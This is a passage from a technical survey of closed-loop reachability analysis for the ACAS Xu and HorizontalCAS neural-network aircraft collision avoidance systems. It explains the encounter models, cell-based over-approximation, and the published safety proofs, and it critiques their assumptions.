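# Closed-loop reachability analysis of the ACAS Xu neural networks in aircraft encounters

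## ACAS Xu, the encounter geometry and what a closed-loop proof must show

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), whose version for large manned aircraft, ACAS Xa, issues climb and descend instructions. This section concerns the part of ACAS Xu that issues turn advisories. Once a second, it takes the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and returns one of five advisories for the aircraft that carries the system (the ownship). The system is meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally while they have no vertical separation.

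An early version of the system used a very large lookup table, and a group at Stanford University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory trained small neural networks to replace it. Those networks are now among the most common test cases in neural network verification, the field that proves properties of a network's outputs. Most of that work concerns a single evaluation of a single network. Closed-loop reachability analysis instead combines the networks with the equations of motion of the two aircraft and computes the states the aircraft can reach over time. The aim is to prove that no encounter ends in an NMAC or, failing that, to find one that does.

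### The lookup table and the 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu modeled collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities and carries a penalty or reward. They used dynamic programming to score every advisory in every state on a grid of possible encounters. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning the grid by a factor of 180 left 120 million states with five scores each, a little over 2 GB. In flight, the system looks up the grid state nearest to the measured one and takes the advisory with the best score. Certifying new avionics hardware is slow and expensive, and the three researchers estimated that the scores would have to fit in under 120 MB to run on older certified hardware.

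Their first replacement, a single 2.4 MB network, matched the table well but took 50 times as long to run. They therefore split the data by two of the seven state variables, the previous advisory and tau, and trained a separate small network on each piece. Tau is the number of seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and it is zero when both fly at the same altitude. Five previous advisories and nine tau values make 45 networks. Only one runs each second, which brought the running time back to that of the table.

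*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the public set of 45 networks to the verification literature, along with a solver for proving properties of such networks. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The public networks select the advisory with the lowest score, but the 2018 paper describes the highest as best, so anyone writing a simulator from the papers should check the sign.

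Katz and colleagues label each network *N* with two indices. The first index is the previous advisory, numbered in the order clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. The second is the position of tau in the list of nine values. For example, *N*(2,3) is used when the last advisory was weak left and tau is 5. At equal altitude tau stays at zero, so only the five networks *N*(1,1) to *N*(5,1) run.

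The papers disagree about the tau values. Katz and colleagues list 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds, as does *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023). *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives the sixth value as 50. This seems to be more than a misprint, because Bak and Tran's appendix traces a collision in which tau counts down from 75 to 0, and the simulation switches to the sixth network at tau 55 and to the fifth at tau 35. Those are the midpoints between 60 and 50 and between 50 and 20, where rounding to the nearest value would switch networks if the list contained 50. With 40, the switches would come just below 51 and 31, so the two versions run different networks for tau from 51 to 55 and from 31 to 35. Julian and Kochenderfer, who trained the networks, co-wrote the Reluplex paper with Katz,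 so 40 is more likely to be correct. The choice does not affect collisions at equal altitude, but it might affect the traced collision, which should be rerun with 40.

The public networks approximate the table of an early prototype, not the fielded system. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of these networks, state by state, with the certified tables. There are five certified tables, one per previous advisory, each 944 MB with ten tau values and about 90 million states. The networks agreed with the tables 92 to 99% of the time where the table gives clear of conflict, but only 57 to 70% of the time where it gives a turn. The prototype used a different grid, so the disagreement probably comes from both compression errors and later changes to the logic. In either case, a collision found with the public networks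 may not occur with the certified tables.

### State variables and motion

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | range: distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | bearing: direction of the intruder, counter-clockwise from the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| ψ | heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| *v*own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
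| *v*int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| tau | seconds until loss of vertical separation | nine values, 0 to 100 |
| *a*prev | previous advisory | five values |

The first five rows are the inputs of a network, and the last two select which network runs. The advisories are clear of conflict (COC), weak left and weak right (WL, WR) at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right (SL, SR) at 3 degrees per second. When the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (about ten nautical miles) apart, the advisory is always COC.

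A closed-loop proof must assume how the aircraft flies under COC, because in practice the advisory leaves the operator free to manoeuvre. Bak and Tran treat it as straight flight, with a turn rate of zero, as do Sheikhi and Bak. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, allow any turn up to 1.5 degrees per second in either direction. They study HorizontalCAS, their open-source system inspired by early ACAS Xu. A proof that assumes straight flight does not cover an operator who receives COC and then turns towards the intruder.

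For the motion, nearly all the studies use the Dubins model. Each aircraft is a point that moves at constant speed *v* along its heading ω, and the heading changes at the rate *u*:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\omega,\qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\omega,\qquad \dot{\omega} = u$$

For the ownship *u* is the commanded turn rate in radians per second, positive to the left. For the intruder it is usually zero, so the intruder flies straight. The sine and cosine make these equations nonlinear, but a change of variables removes that difficulty for one second at a time. If the state holds the velocity components instead of speed and heading, the equations become

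$$\dot{x} = v_x,\quad \dot{y} = v_y,\quad \dot{v}_x = -u\,v_y,\quad \dot{v}_y = u\,v_x$$

and while *u* stays constant, as it does between two advisories, they are linear. One matrix then carries any state to its successor a second later. Star sets, a way of describing many states at once by linear inequalities, exploit exactly this.

Before each evaluation the simulation has to convert positions into what the networks take as input. With Δx and Δy for the intruder's position minus the ownship's,

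$$\rho = \sqrt{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2},\qquad \theta = \operatorname{atan2}(\Delta y, \Delta x) - \omega_{own},\qquad \psi = \omega_{int} - \omega_{own}$$

with both angles brought back into the interval from −π to π by adding or subtracting full turns. The function atan2 takes the two differences separately and so knows the quadrant. Two of the papers are loose here. Bak and Tran print the ordinary arctangent of Δy/Δx, which gives the same answer for an intruder due east and one due west. Sheikhi and Bak print the arctangent of Δy/(Δx + ρ), which is half the angle wanted; the half-angle identity needs a factor of 2 in front.

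Bak and Tran's runs still seem to have been right. In the first row of their first trace, the bearing is 63.35° and the relative heading is −110.66°. Their intruder flies due east, so the ownship's heading is 110.66° and the intruder lies in the direction 174°, almost due west of the ownship. With those headings and speeds, the range should shrink by about the 1,170 ft that the trace shows over the next second. The one-argument formula would have put the intruder at −6°, on the wrong side of the ownship. Anyone who codes the system from the printed equations alone would get a different controller.

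### One second of an encounter, in numbers

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) uses an example with speeds of 700 ft/s for the ownship and 600 ft/s for the intruder, at equal altitude. At those speeds, suppose the ownship is at the origin, flying along the x-axis, and the intruder is 8,000 ft directly ahead, flying straight toward it. The network inputs are ρ = 8,000 ft, θ = 0 and ψ = 180°. The last advisory was COC, so *N*(1,1) runs. Suppose it returns strong left.

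The turn rate is 3 degrees per second, or 0.05236 radians per second. Integrating the Dubins equations over one second, as Julian and Kochenderfer do, gives

$$x' = v\,\frac{\sin u}{u} = 699.7\ \text{ft},\qquad y' = v\,\frac{1-\cos u}{u} = 18.3\ \text{ft}$$

The ownship has moved 699.7 ft forward and 18.3 ft sideways, and its heading is now 3°. The intruder has moved 600 ft and is at (7,400, 0). The range is now 6,700 ft. The line from the ownship to the intruder is at −0.16°, and subtracting the ownship's 3° heading gives a bearing of −3.16°. The relative heading is 177°. The next evaluation uses the new range, bearing and relative heading with the same two speeds, but in a different network, *N*(4,1), because the previous advisory is now strong left.

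Sideways distance grows roughly with the square of the time spent turning, so a short delay in starting the turn can noticeably reduce the separation. If the ownship holds the strong left turn from 8,000 ft, the two aircraft pass about 690 ft apart. If it flies straight for one more second and begins the same turn at 6,700 ft, they pass about 485 ft apart, which is an NMAC. Modelling conventions for when an advisory takes effect can therefore determine whether an encounter ends in an NMAC. Bak and Tran compute each advisory at the start of a second and apply it during that second, while Clavière and colleagues allow a full second for the computation and apply the command in the next, as real avionics would.

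### Why one correct evaluation does not exclude a collision

Verification of these networks began with open-loop properties, statements of the form "for every input in this region, the output satisfies this condition". The best known is the third in the Reluplex paper. Its region is an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, on a nearly opposite heading (ψ at least 3.10), with the ownship at 980 ft/s or faster and the intruder at 960 ft/s or faster. The condition is that COC does not get the best score. Katz and colleagues proved it for 42 of the 45 networks in just under eight hours of computing. (They left out the three networks for a previous COC and a tau of 60 or more.)

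The statement is true, and at equal altitude every encounter in its region ends in an NMAC. The aircraft close at a minimum of about 1,940 ft/s, so they meet in less than a second. In one second, a strong turn at 980 ft/s moves the ownship only 26 ft sideways, and the aircraft pass within 200 ft of each other whatever the advisory. The network's advisory is sensible but comes far too late, and the proof does not show how the aircraft got there or whether earlier advisories could have kept them apart.

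Failing an open-loop property does not show that a network is dangerous either. The second property in the same paper requires that COC never be the worst-scored advisory for a distant and much slower intruder. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues accepted the failures because the networks favour repeating the previous advisory, and so may continue a turn after it has stopped being useful. Julian and Kochenderfer call such input-output properties "only sanity checks". Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advisories avoids collisions, and suggested combining their work with earlier work on the lookup table to find out.

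Simulation does cover whole encounters. Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million of them with varied geometry and sensor noise, and the probability of an NMAC was 1.472 in 10,000 with the table and 1.451 in 10,000 with the final networks. On average, the networks are therefore as good as the table. But a sample cannot rule out NMACs in the encounters it missed, and Bak and Tran point out that when a simulation includes noise, one cannot tell whether the noise or the advisories caused a given collision.

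A closed-loop property is a claim about the whole chain. Write *s* for the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft together with tau, and *F* with subscript *a* for one second of motion under advisory *a*. Then the system runs as

$$a_k = \arg\min N_{a_{k-1},\,\tau_k}(\rho_k,\theta_k,\psi_k,v_{own},v_{int}),\qquad s_{k+1} = F_{a_k}(s_k)$$

from a starting state with COC as the previous advisory. Bak and Tran start wherever the range exceeds 60,760 ft, just outside the system's reach. The claim to prove is that no such chain ever arrives at a state with ρ under 500 ft and tau equal to zero. It has to hold for all starting positions and headings, for every pair of speeds in the operating range, and for two vertical cases: tau fixed at zero, and tau counting down by one each second from any starting value.

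A proof has to assume something about the intruder, because one that is faster than the ownship and deliberately steers at it will hit it whatever the advisories are. Bak and Tran assume a straight-flying intruder, constant speeds, perfect sensors and exact turns that begin immediately, because a system should be safe at least under these conditions. A proof under these assumptions is a weak guarantee for real flight, but a collision under them is strong evidence against the networks.

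The aircraft's motion between the one-second steps also matters. Two aircraft in the region of the third Reluplex property can close at up to 2,400 ft/s, fast enough to cross the 1,000 ft width of the collision circle in about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, aircraft 1,500 ft apart would pass each other and be 900 ft apart at the next step. Checking positions only once a second, as Bak and Tran do, would miss that NMAC. Any collision found this way is real within the model, but a "safe" verdict doesn't rule out collisions between steps. Clavière and colleagues object to an earlier analysis on this ground and also bound the motion between steps.

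### Reachable sets, forwards and backwards

The reachable set is the set of all states that the system can get to from a given set of starting states. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so most methods compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If the over-approximation contains no NMAC, neither does the reachable set, so the system is safe from those starting states. If the over-approximation does contain an NMAC, the result is inconclusive, because the NMAC states may not be reachable. The usual remedy is to split the starting set into smaller cells (boxes of states that the method handles as one unit) and try again.

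A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and over-approximation is the standard way to achieve that. It is complete if it also never declares a safe system unsafe. A system can be proved unsafe with a counterexample, a concrete starting state from which the simulated system reaches an NMAC. Failing to find a counterexample through direct search does not prove the system safe.

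The computed reachable set gains extra states mostly where a cell crosses a boundary between advisories. Suppose a tool bounds the five scores over a cell and finds that either weak left or strong left could have the lowest. The network gives each state in the cell one advisory, but the bounds don't determine which, so the tool moves the whole cell under both. Half of the states it carries forward may result from turns the network would not have advised. Smaller cells are less likely to cross a boundary, but they require more network queries. Katz and colleagues showed that such queries are NP-complete in general, and each of the 300 ReLUs can require up to two cases.

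A forward search begins with the starting states and applies the two steps, advisory and motion, until the intruder has passed. Clavière and colleagues search forward from where the ownship's sensors first pick up the intruder. Much of the computation goes into encounters in which the aircraft never come close. A backward search begins with the NMAC states and computes which states could have led there a second earlier. The motion is easy to reverse, since flying a turn backwards is again a linear map, but the networks are not, so the method must check that the right network would have issued the advisory at each candidate predecessor. Bak and Tran search backwards and make this check finite by rounding states to a grid before the network runs (state quantization). If every backward path ends before it reaches the starting range, the system is safe.

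Much of the difficulty in both forward and backward search comes from the previous advisory. The controller's output depends on it, so the same geometry can yield a right turn after one advisory and COC after another. A forward search must keep cells with different previous advisories separate, even when they cover the same positions. A backward search must try five possible earlier advisories at every step, because each one selects a different network. In the worst case the number of command sequences multiplies by five every second, and the collisions that Bak and Tran trace in full last from 59 to 159 seconds. In practice most branches vanish, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

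The position uncertainty caused by an uncertain heading grows with distance flown. A one-degree uncertainty in the heading of an intruder flying at 600 ft/s becomes a 628 ft uncertainty in its position after a minute, which is more than the radius of the collision circle. The initial cells must therefore be small in all five dimensions (two for relative position, one for relative heading, two for speed). The possible positions after a turn with an uncertain heading lie along an arc, so a tool that represents sets as flat-sided shapes must either enclose the arc with extra space or split it into pieces. Even when velocity components keep the motion linear, every network evaluation requires a nonlinear conversion to range and bearing.

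The bearing also jumps from −π to π when an intruder crosses directly behind the ownship. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran traced one collision in which the advisory changed from weak left to strong right at that moment, a few seconds before the NMAC, and they consider the jump the likely cause.

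## Julian and Kochenderfer: dividing the encounter space into cells

In 2019 Julian and Kochenderfer proved that two neural network collision avoidance systems cannot reach an NMAC, provided the aircraft keep within stated limits. Before starting a forward search, they divide the encounter space into small cells and use a verification tool to list every advisory that a network could give somewhere in each cell. The search then uses these lists instead of the networks to follow, second by second, which cells lead to which.

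Parts of the ACAS X family were unfinished and not public at the time, so Julian and Kochenderfer wrote their own systems. VerticalCAS, modeled on an early version of ACAS Xa, issues climb and descend advisories. HorizontalCAS issues the five turn advisories of an early version of ACAS Xu. Using the same approach as ACAS Xu, they solved a Markov decision process to produce a table of scores and trained small networks on it. Their proofs apply to these networks, not to the 45 public ACAS Xu networks.

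### The algorithm

The general method comes from an earlier paper of the same year. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, tried it on a toy problem and on a first version of VerticalCAS. For collision avoidance it runs like this:

1. Cut the encounter space into cells. Each cell is a box of geometries, together with one value of tau and one previous advisory.
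2. For each cell *c*, find the set *A*(*c*) of advisories that the network gives anywhere in the cell. The tool for this is ReluVal. For each advisory, the question is whether some point in the cell gives that advisory the best score. ReluVal either finds such a point or proves that none exists.
3. Collect the starting cells, meaning every state in which the system might first have to act. Call this set *R*(0).
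4. For each cell in the current set and each advisory in *A*(*c*), compute a region that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later. The turn rate or acceleration may lie anywhere in a stated range.
5. Add every cell that this region touches to the next set, even if it touches only a corner.
6. Stop if the new set contains an NMAC cell, or if it is the same as the previous set. Otherwise go back to step 4.

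The method adds extra states in three ways. Step 4 moves the whole cell under every advisory in *A*(*c*), although each point in the cell has only one advisory. The region step 4 computes is also a little larger than the true set of next states whenever the motion is nonlinear. Step 5 then rounds that region up to whole cells. All three only add states, so the method is sound.

The ReluVal queries don't depend on how the pilot responds, so their results can be reused when the limits on the motion change. This saves time because the queries are the slow part. In the toy problem, the queries took 73 seconds for 341,523 cells, and computing the reachable set then took a couple of seconds. Reluplex took 57,360 seconds for the same cells. Sampling 100 random points per cell took 173 seconds and missed an advisory in one cell, which is enough to invalidate a proof.

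### Why a steady set covers all later time

The proof has to cover unlimited time, so reaching tau = 0 without an NMAC is not enough. Two aircraft at the same altitude can stay there, and in the vertical system an intruder can fly directly above or below the ownship indefinitely, in the same direction and at the same speed. Step 6 makes it possible for the proof to cover unlimited time.

Write *G* for one round of steps 4 and 5, so that *R*(*t*+1) = *G*(*R*(*t*)). While tau is counting down, the networks in use change, and so does *G*. Once tau is zero nothing in *G* depends on the time any more. Suppose that at some later second *T* the set stops changing. Then

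$$R(T+2) = G(R(T+1)) = G(R(T)) = R(T+1) = R(T)$$

and by the same step every later set equals *R*(*T*) too. The aircraft are still moving, but each cell in the set leads only to cells in the set. If none of them is an NMAC cell, no NMAC can ever happen.

The sets may not settle in this way. Because there are finitely many cells, there are finitely many possible sets, so the sequence must eventually repeat and could end in a cycle. Julian and Kochenderfer recommend checking for one. A cycle without NMAC cells would be an equally good proof. In their collision avoidance experiments, the sets always settled.

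### VerticalCAS

In VerticalCAS, tau is the number of seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and an NMAC occurs if they are less than 100 ft apart vertically after that. Nine networks, one per previous advisory, take three inputs: the intruder's relative altitude *h*, the ownship's vertical rate and tau. Each has five hidden layers of 25 units and nine outputs, one for COC and eight for instructions about climbing or descending. The networks take up 103 KB, compared with 1.22 GB for the table, and match its advisory in 94.9% of states. In the proof, the intruder flies level.

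The researchers divided the range of *h* from −3,000 to 3,000 ft into 380 segments, with the narrowest near zero. Combined with 43 segments for the vertical rate and 40 for tau, this gave 653,600 cells. Checking nine advisories in nine networks took 52.5 million ReluVal queries and 5.54 CPU-hours, or about 0.4 milliseconds a query. In the earlier paper, 32.8 million Reluplex queries on slightly smaller networks took 175 CPU-hours.

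The vertical motion is simple enough to follow by hand. If the ownship's vertical rate is *w* and its acceleration is *a*, then after one second

$$h' = h - w - \tfrac{1}{2}a,\qquad w' = w + a$$

For example, a cell might have the intruder 200 to 210 ft above the ownship and the ownship climbing at 0 to 2 ft/s. If the advisory is to descend, with a downward acceleration of 11.2 to 13.2 ft/s², then a second later the intruder's relative altitude *h*′ is between 203.6 and 216.6 ft, and the ownship's vertical rate *w*′ is between −13.2 and −9.2 ft/s. A rectangle with those bounds includes states the aircraft cannot reach. Its corner at 203.6 ft and −13.2 ft/s would require the weakest and strongest accelerations at once. Julian and Kochenderfer exclude such corners by also bounding 2*h*′ + *w*′. The acceleration cancels in this sum, leaving 2*h* − *w*, which lies between 398 and 420 in this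 cell. The sum at the impossible corner is 394, so that corner is excluded.

The search starts from all cells at tau = 40. At every step it also adds the cells at the highest and lowest relative altitude, because an intruder could climb or descend into range with less than 40 seconds left. For the pilot's response, the researchers began with the average accelerations used in the original decision process, 12.2 ft/s² for a first instruction and 13.4 ft/s² for a strengthened one. Under COC they allowed up to 3 ft/s² either way. They then widened every range by a slack δ, increasing δ until the proof failed.

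| Slack δ (ft/s²) | Smallest separation at tau = 0 (ft) | Smallest separation in the steady set (ft) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 530 | yes |
| 1 | 375 | 530 | yes |
| 2 | 215 | 510 | yes |
| 3 | 200 | 510 | yes |
| 4 | 113 | 420 | yes |
| 5 | 101 | 420 | yes |
| 6 | 12 | none | no |

Without slack, the reachable set settles 29 seconds after tau reaches zero. The separation is larger by then than at tau = 0 because the ownship keeps climbing or descending away from the intruder.

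With a slack of 5 ft/s², the pilot can respond to a first instruction with any acceleration from 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s², a wider range than the 8.33 to 16.1 ft/s² assumed in the decision process behind the table. The slack also covers the range assumed for strengthened instructions. For COC, however, the decision process allows up to 10.7 ft/s² in either direction, while the proof covers only 8. The guarantee therefore excludes a pilot who has had no alert and accelerates harder than that. It also excludes an intruder that climbs or descends.

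At a slack of 6 the computed set comes within 12 ft of the intruder, and the published pseudocode returns "Unsafe". This means only that the over-approximation contains an NMAC. Julian and Kochenderfer say that over-approximation alone could produce this result, and that their method is "unable to prove that the real system will be unsafe". Their toy problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get over a hill while a disturbance acts on its engine, gives some idea of how large the effect can be. The method proved that the car always gets over the hill for disturbances up to 0.25. In 10,000 simulations per setting, with the disturbance always working against it, the car succeeded for every disturbance below 0.5. The simulations are not a proof, but they suggest that the method could prove success only up to about half the disturbance the car can withstand.

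### HorizontalCAS

Turning is harder to analyse than climbing. HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight tau values (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 seconds). The actual tau is rounded down to one of these values. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 units, for a total of 125 ReLUs, compared with 300 in a public ACAS Xu network. The speeds are fixed at 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder, which leaves three inputs.

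The first networks took range, bearing and relative heading. A box in range and bearing is a piece of a ring, and moving it requires converting to Cartesian coordinates, shifting the aircraft and converting back, with loose bounds at each conversion. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore retrained the networks on *x* = ρ cos θ and *y* = ρ sin θ, the intruder's distance along and across the ownship's heading. They computed the table as before and changed only the networks' position inputs.

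Even so, the motion mixes sines and cosines of the headings and turn rates. The researchers split each new coordinate into the part that straight flight would give and small corrections for turning, which contain the factors

$$e_1(u) = \frac{u-\sin u}{u},\qquad e_2(u) = \frac{1-\cos u}{u}$$

Both factors are zero when the turn rate *u* is zero. The method bounds each term on its own, sums the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, and rotates the result to the ownship's new heading. This is safe but can make the bounds wider than necessary, because two terms may reach their worst cases at different headings.

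The grid has 360 one-degree segments for relative heading and a fine mesh of positions near the ownship, making 74.1 million cells in all. Checking each cell for five advisories in each of 40 networks required 14.8 billion queries, which took 227 CPU-hours, or about 55 microseconds per query. The search starts from every cell at tau = 80 and keeps adding the cells at the edge of the sensing range to allow for an intruder appearing there at any time.

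At first every state is reachable. As tau counts down, an unreachable zone opens around the ownship, and by tau = 0 it contains the whole NMAC region. The reachable set stops changing 115 seconds later. The method proves a separation of at least 1,046 ft, about twice what is needed. It checks positions only once a second, but no moment is more than half a second from a check, and at these speeds the range changes by at most 385 ft/s. If the 1,046 ft bound holds at every check from tau = 0 onwards, the aircraft are never closer than about 850 ft between checks.

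The proof without slack covers less than the description of the system suggests. In the decision process behind the table, the ownship may turn at up to 1.5 degrees per second in either direction under COC, and the intruder at up to 1 degree per second. The proof replaces both with straight flight and gives every advisory one exact turn rate. For strong turns, the published table of limits lists 3.5 degrees per second, although the decision process allows 2 to 4, with a midpoint of 3. The published table also swaps the signs of strong left and strong right, almost certainly a misprint, since turning the wrong way would hardly have kept the aircraft apart. If the program used 3.5, the proof does not cover an aircraft that makes its strong turns at 3.0. The proof also assumes exact sensing and an immediate response throughout. With a 5% error in the measured position, the method could not prove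 the networks safe.

### Why a little slack broke the proof

Even a slight increase in the slack Julian and Kochenderfer allowed in the turn rates brought an NMAC into the computed set. They name smaller cells and more robust networks as possible remedies, but don't discuss which part of the calculation causes the problem. Their bounds on relative heading suggest which part it is.

Suppose each aircraft's turn rate is uncertain by δ. After one second under COC, a cell covering relative headings from ψ₁ to ψ₂ can lead to any heading from ψ₁ − 2δ to ψ₂ + 2δ. With δ = 0, the cell leads only to itself. With δ = 0.1 degrees per second, the range extends 0.2 degrees past the cell on each side, and because step 5 works in whole cells, both one-degree neighbours join the set. Their neighbours join a second later, and so on. After ten seconds the computed heading has spread by ten degrees in each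 direction, while the real one can have drifted by only two. Any positive δ up to 0.5 degrees per second, however small, gives the same computed spread. Positions spread in a similar way. An uncertainty of 0.1 degrees in the ownship's heading shifts an intruder 20,000 ft away by 35 ft, and a shift of any size into the next cell adds the whole cell.

Julian and Kochenderfer changed the networks. The decision process penalizes every advisory other than COC to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily. They lowered that penalty and solved the process again, which produced a table with turn advisories over a larger area around the ownship. Networks trained on this table advise turns earlier and keep the aircraft farther apart, which leaves room for errors to accumulate before the reachable set reaches the NMAC region. Using their reachability method, they proved these networks safe with a slack of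 0.2 degrees per second.

The drawback is more frequent alerts, and the paper doesn't report how many. The turn-rate error of 0.2 degrees per second is also small, since the decision process assumes that a weak turn may be off by 0.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 1. The horizontal proof therefore covers only a fraction of the planned responses to an alert, while the vertical proof covers all of them.

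### Equal speeds

The researchers also tried an intruder as fast as the ownship, but the method could not verify safety. They attributed this to over-approximation, which let the intruder come closer in the analysis than it could in reality.

Two aircraft on parallel courses at the same speed do not move relative to each other. Suppose the intruder's cell includes headings up to one degree towards the ownship. At 200 ft/s, the intruder then drifts inwards by at most 3.5 ft in a second. That is enough to touch the next cell, so the method adds that whole cell to the reachable set. In the following second, an intruder at the far edge of the added cell can drift into the cell after it. The reachable set therefore advances one whole cell every second, however wide the cells are.

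Smaller cells would slow it down but not stop it. Julian and Kochenderfer had met the same trouble in the toy problem, where some cells led back to themselves, and had divided those cells until they no longer did. That never works when the two aircraft fly parallel courses at equal speeds, because their relative position doesn't change and so stays inside the cell, however small it is. An intruder flying at 185 ft/s always moves at least 15 ft/s relative to an ownship flying straight at 200 ft/s, so it leaves a sufficiently short cell in one time step.

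They add that the method can never succeed against an intruder that turns and has at least as much control as the ownship, because such an intruder can chase the ownship into an NMAC. But in the model without slack the intruder flies straight, so the method's failure there is not evidence of a collision.

The ACAS Xu networks are meant for intruders flying at anything from 0 to 1,200 ft/s, so the single pair of speeds in this proof is a small and rather favourable part of the problem. Covering ranges of speed would add two dimensions to the grid. If each speed were divided into only ten segments, there would be a hundred times as many cells and queries, and the proof would take more than 20,000 CPU-hours at the same time per query. Bak and Tran later analysed the same pair of speeds with a faster method.

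### How close may an intruder start?

HorizontalCAS normally begins to act when an intruder crosses the edge of its range. With several intruders about, the system might have to let one come closer while it avoids another. Julian and Kochenderfer used the same search to find how close that can be. They removed from the starting set every position inside a circle around a point ahead of the ownship, so that the starting positions satisfy

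$$(x - v_{own}t)^2 + y^2 > (v_{own}t + d)^2$$

The circle is centred on the ownship's position after *t* seconds of straight flight. An intruder no faster than the ownship can travel at most *v*own·*t* in that time, so if it starts outside the circle, it cannot be within *d* of the ownship at time *t*. It cannot get that close earlier either, because the circles for shorter times lie inside this one.

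They set *d* to 2,000 ft and tried times of 20 and 24 seconds. For 20 seconds, the circle has its centre 4,000 ft ahead and a radius of 6,000 ft, and the computed set reached an NMAC. For 24 seconds, the centre is 4,800 ft ahead and the radius is 6,800 ft, and the method proved safety. The system may therefore ignore an intruder until it is 11,600 ft dead ahead, or 2,000 ft directly behind, and still avoid it. An intruder somewhat closer than that may also be avoidable, since the failure to prove safety at 20 seconds does not prove that a collision would occur. The researchers see a use for this result in verification, because the cells for distant intruders can be coarse if the networks' behaviour there makes no difference.

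### Small unmanned aircraft

Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, applied the method to a table closer to a real product, an early prototype of the horizontal table for ACAS sXu, the family's system for small drones. From this table, which has 121 million states, they trained 50 networks, each with five hidden layers of 30 units. The networks take up 792 KB, about 1/2,600 of the table's size, and give the same advisory as the table in 94.4% of states.

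Julian and Kochenderfer first examined the networks one evaluation at a time. They grouped neighbouring table states with the same advisory into boxes and measured the fraction of each box's volume where the network gives that advisory. In a sample of about 1% of the boxes, the median network agreed over 99.66% of the volume and the worst over 67.03%, so agreement with the table could not serve as a guarantee.

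For the closed loop they fixed the ownship at 186 ft/s and the intruder at 142 ft/s, and allowed no slack. A grid of 6.86 million cells was inconclusive. With finer position segments, 34.6 million cells in total, the method proved a separation of 1,000 ft when the aircraft reach the same altitude. The networks and the motion were the same in both runs, so the coarse run had failed to prove the safety of a system that was safe. The finer grid had five times as many cells but took only about a third longer, four hours per network instead of three, because ReluVal is faster on small boxes.

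Networks that disagree with their table in places can still be safe in closed loop. Julian (2020) explains in his thesis, *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks*, that a bad advisory does no harm in a state that earlier advisories keep the aircraft from reaching. But the closed-loop proof covers only one of the table's 72 speed pairs (6 ownship speeds and 12 intruder speeds), so the 67% network may go wrong mostly at speeds that nobody checked in closed loop.

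Since the table also assigns an advisory to every state, Irfan and colleagues could run the same search on it in place of the networks. Without slack, the method proved a separation of only 781 ft for the table, against 1,000 ft for the networks. With a slack of 0.1 degrees per second, the figures were 410 ft and 819 ft, and with 0.2 the method could prove neither safe. They took this as a sign that compression does not degrade safety. However, these figures are lower bounds, and the table's could be smaller either because the table is less safe or because its over-approximation is looser. The table's advisory changes in steps along lines of constant range and bearing, which cut across the Cartesian cells, so more cells may contain two advisories. Still, the result is evidence against the networks being much worse than the table.

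They also started the search only with intruders at maximum range and at the ownship's altitude, so it left out intruders that climb or descend to that altitude at closer range.

| Slack δ (degrees per second) | Separation proved for the table (ft) | Separation proved for the networks (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2,756 | 2,601 |
| 0.1 | 1,789 | 2,545 |
| 0.2 | 1,778 | 2,438 |
| 0.3 | 541 | 993 |
| 0.4 | 485 | 922 |
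| 0.5 | 460 | 820 |

The networks pass at every setting, and the table fails to reach 500 ft from 0.4 upwards. Both columns drop sharply between 0.2 and 0.3. The grid is probably the cause again, since nothing special happens to a real aircraft at 0.25 degrees per second. During a turn of 1.5 or 3.5 degrees per second, a one-degree heading cell lands half in each of two cells. It stays within those two until the slack exceeds 0.25, then spreads into four.

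The choice of speeds limits this proof in the same way as it limits the HorizontalCAS proof. Irfan and colleagues describe ACAS sXu as protection against manned aircraft and large drones, but the intruder is again slower than the ownship, and its 142 ft/s (84 knots) is slow for a manned aircraft. Most of the traffic that a small drone has to avoid would be faster than the drone, and the method then has the same trouble as it had with equal speeds. The paper also prints the same limit of 3.5 degrees per second for strong turns, although its text gives 3.0.

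### From a verdict to a probability

In this method, an NMAC that requires a thousand unlikely turns in a row counts for as much as one that happens on every flight. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, set out to remove that limitation. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) They keep the cells and the sets of possible advisories, but attach a probability to each response of the aircraft and compute an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC from every cell:

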